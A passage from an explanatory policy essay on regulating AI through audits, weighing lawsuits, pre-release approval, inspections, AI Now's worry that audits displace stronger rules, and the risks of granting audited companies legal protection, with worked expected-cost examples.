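However, lawsuits come too late to prevent the first injury, and a settlement may keep the evidence secret. Lawsuits also deter less when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so its owners have too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

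Requiring approval before release shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. An inconclusive audit then keeps a model off the market, whereas normally the model stays on sale unless the regulator can show a violation. The regulator also sees the model before the public does and can compare it with every other model submitted for approval. One Senate bill on AI would require developers to submit to government testing before release.

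But officials who approve models face the same limits on testing as auditors, and their mistakes can delay useful products as well as let dangerous ones through. Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. A regulator would have needed rules on how companies test and use models internally.

| Source of information | What a regulator can learn that an audit may not show | Main blind spot |
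|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Facts outside the auditor's agreed scope, including testimony that the regulator compels | Companies that nobody has a reason to inspect |
| Incident reports | Failures that nobody thought to test for | Incidents that a company misses, hides or need not report |
| Lawsuits | What happened to one person, and who knew of the danger | Harm that victims cannot trace to a company |
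| Approval before release | Whether the developer can show that a model meets a standard before anyone buys it | Internal use, and what customers do later |

### Do audits crowd out stronger rules?

The AI Now Institute argues that the focus on audits is displacing measures that would change the industry more deeply. Companies can absorb the process an audit requires as a cost of doing business, whereas a ban on a harmful use could force them to give up a product. The institute sees this as one reason businesses accept process rules more easily. In 2022 Jordan Crenshaw, a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce, told a congressional hearing that prescriptive regulation was premature and that the Chamber supported voluntary frameworks. Microsoft, Google, Meta and other technology companies have also launched their own auditing tools and methods, which gives them influence over how others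 will judge them.

Audits can also narrow the debate. An auditor might ask whether software that detects benefit fraud is equally accurate for every ethnic group, but probably not whether the government should use it at all. The institute quotes Sean McDonald and Ben Gansky, who warn that a focus on fairness and accountability draws energy away from questions like the second one. It adds that giving researchers access to company data can shift the work of finding harm to universities and charities, which have far less money than the companies they study.

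The main reply is that most regulators cannot do the work alone. New York City's enforcement agency admitted that it lacked expertise in AI and discrimination. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Groves concludes that New York's law "resoundingly failed" to create a strong system of hiring audits, but still urges governments to require independent audits of AI. The AI Office is also looking for outside help. It has held a workshop on how qualified and independent external evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts' views on embedding evaluators in AI companies.

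The evidence that audits displace stronger measures is mixed. In Europe, the two coexist. The AI Act bans some practices outright, such as AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and the Commission fined X under the same law that requires platforms to commission audits. Evidence from the United States fits the institute's view better. While President Trump was opposing federal legislation on AI developers, six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. But Congress was already deadlocked, so the pledge may not have displaced anything.

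The institute's claim about industry's influence is better supported. Early plans for New York City's law would have made the vendors of hiring tools responsible for audits, but the final version put the duty on employers. One of Groves's interviewees blamed heavy lobbying by large employment companies for narrowing the law's scope. But audits can also be the stronger measure that lawmakers drop. New York State's legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act and kept the disclosure rules.

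Regulators are short of expertise and need outside experts, but that is no reason to let companies choose them. The Commission has its own legal powers to evaluate a model, and it can appoint members of its 60-person scientific panel to do the evaluation. Private audits also can't make up for a regulator having hardly any technical staff, since somebody has to judge whether the reports are any good.

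Audits can help a regulator decide which developers to inspect. Suppose a regulator has 12 experts and supervises 12 developers. If an inspection takes six experts a year, the regulator can inspect two developers and will know little about the other ten. If checking an audit report takes one expert three months, three experts can check all 12 reports in a year. The other nine can inspect the developer that looks worst and begin on another. This works only if the regulator can tell from the reports which developers are worst. If every developer gets a similar clean report, the regulator has used a quarter of its staff time without learning which ones to inspect.

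### Should a clean audit protect a company?

Companies would have more reason to commission audits if passing one gave them legal protection. The EU already offers a mild version of a presumption of compliance to developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose models, although signing the code is not the same as passing an audit. Christoph explains that the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, while developers that have not signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information.

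Giving audited companies stronger protection from lawsuits can discourage repairs. Suppose a company knows of a fault that its auditor missed. The fault has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm, and the company would lose 80% of the resulting lawsuits. Its expected cost is $4 million (0.1 × 0.8 × $50 million), so it makes sense to spend $2 million on a repair. If stronger protection meant the company would lose fewer than 40% of the lawsuits, its expected cost would fall below $2 million and the repair would no longer save it money.

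If the company can show the court a clean audit as evidence of care, as in California, its chance of losing might fall to 60%. Its expected cost would then be $3 million, so the repair would still be worthwhile. With full immunity, the expected cost would be zero. The company might still make the repair to protect its reputation or its customers, but avoiding damages would no longer be a reason to do so.

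Immunity would also put more pressure on auditors. In this example, a clean report would save the company $1 million if it counted only as evidence, and $4 million if it brought immunity. The company would have four times as much to gain from finding a lenient auditor. Honest auditors would lose work to careless ones unless someone other than the company chose the auditor or regularly repeated the tests.

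A presumption of compliance mainly affects the regulator. Companies benefit from knowing in advance what they need to do, and officials can concentrate on companies without a clean report. But even if officials are allowed to challenge the presumption, an understaffed regulator, often with less access than the auditor had, would seldom manage to overturn it, so the audit might in practice settle whether a company has complied.

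The presumption is easier to defend when officials can repeat the decisive test. If New York City set a pass mark for its impact ratio, officials could recalculate the ratio from the original records. A conclusion that a developer manages catastrophic risks adequately would be harder to check. Any presumption should end when the audit finding expires, or if the company withheld evidence.

Legal protection would be especially risky if companies could hide their failed audits. Birhane and colleagues note that Luminos.Law, a firm that audits AI, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Privilege can let a company keep legal advice from an opponent in court. A company could commission three confidential audits, withhold two bad reports and rely on the good one. A law that gives credit for a clean audit should require the company to disclose every audit of the same system.

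Legislators could reward companies for reporting faults instead of granting immunity for a clean report, which gives companies a reason not to tell their auditors about faults. For example, a regulator might halve the penalty for a company that reports a violation promptly and repairs it, while leaving injured people free to sue. The company would then have a reason to tell its auditor about the fault.
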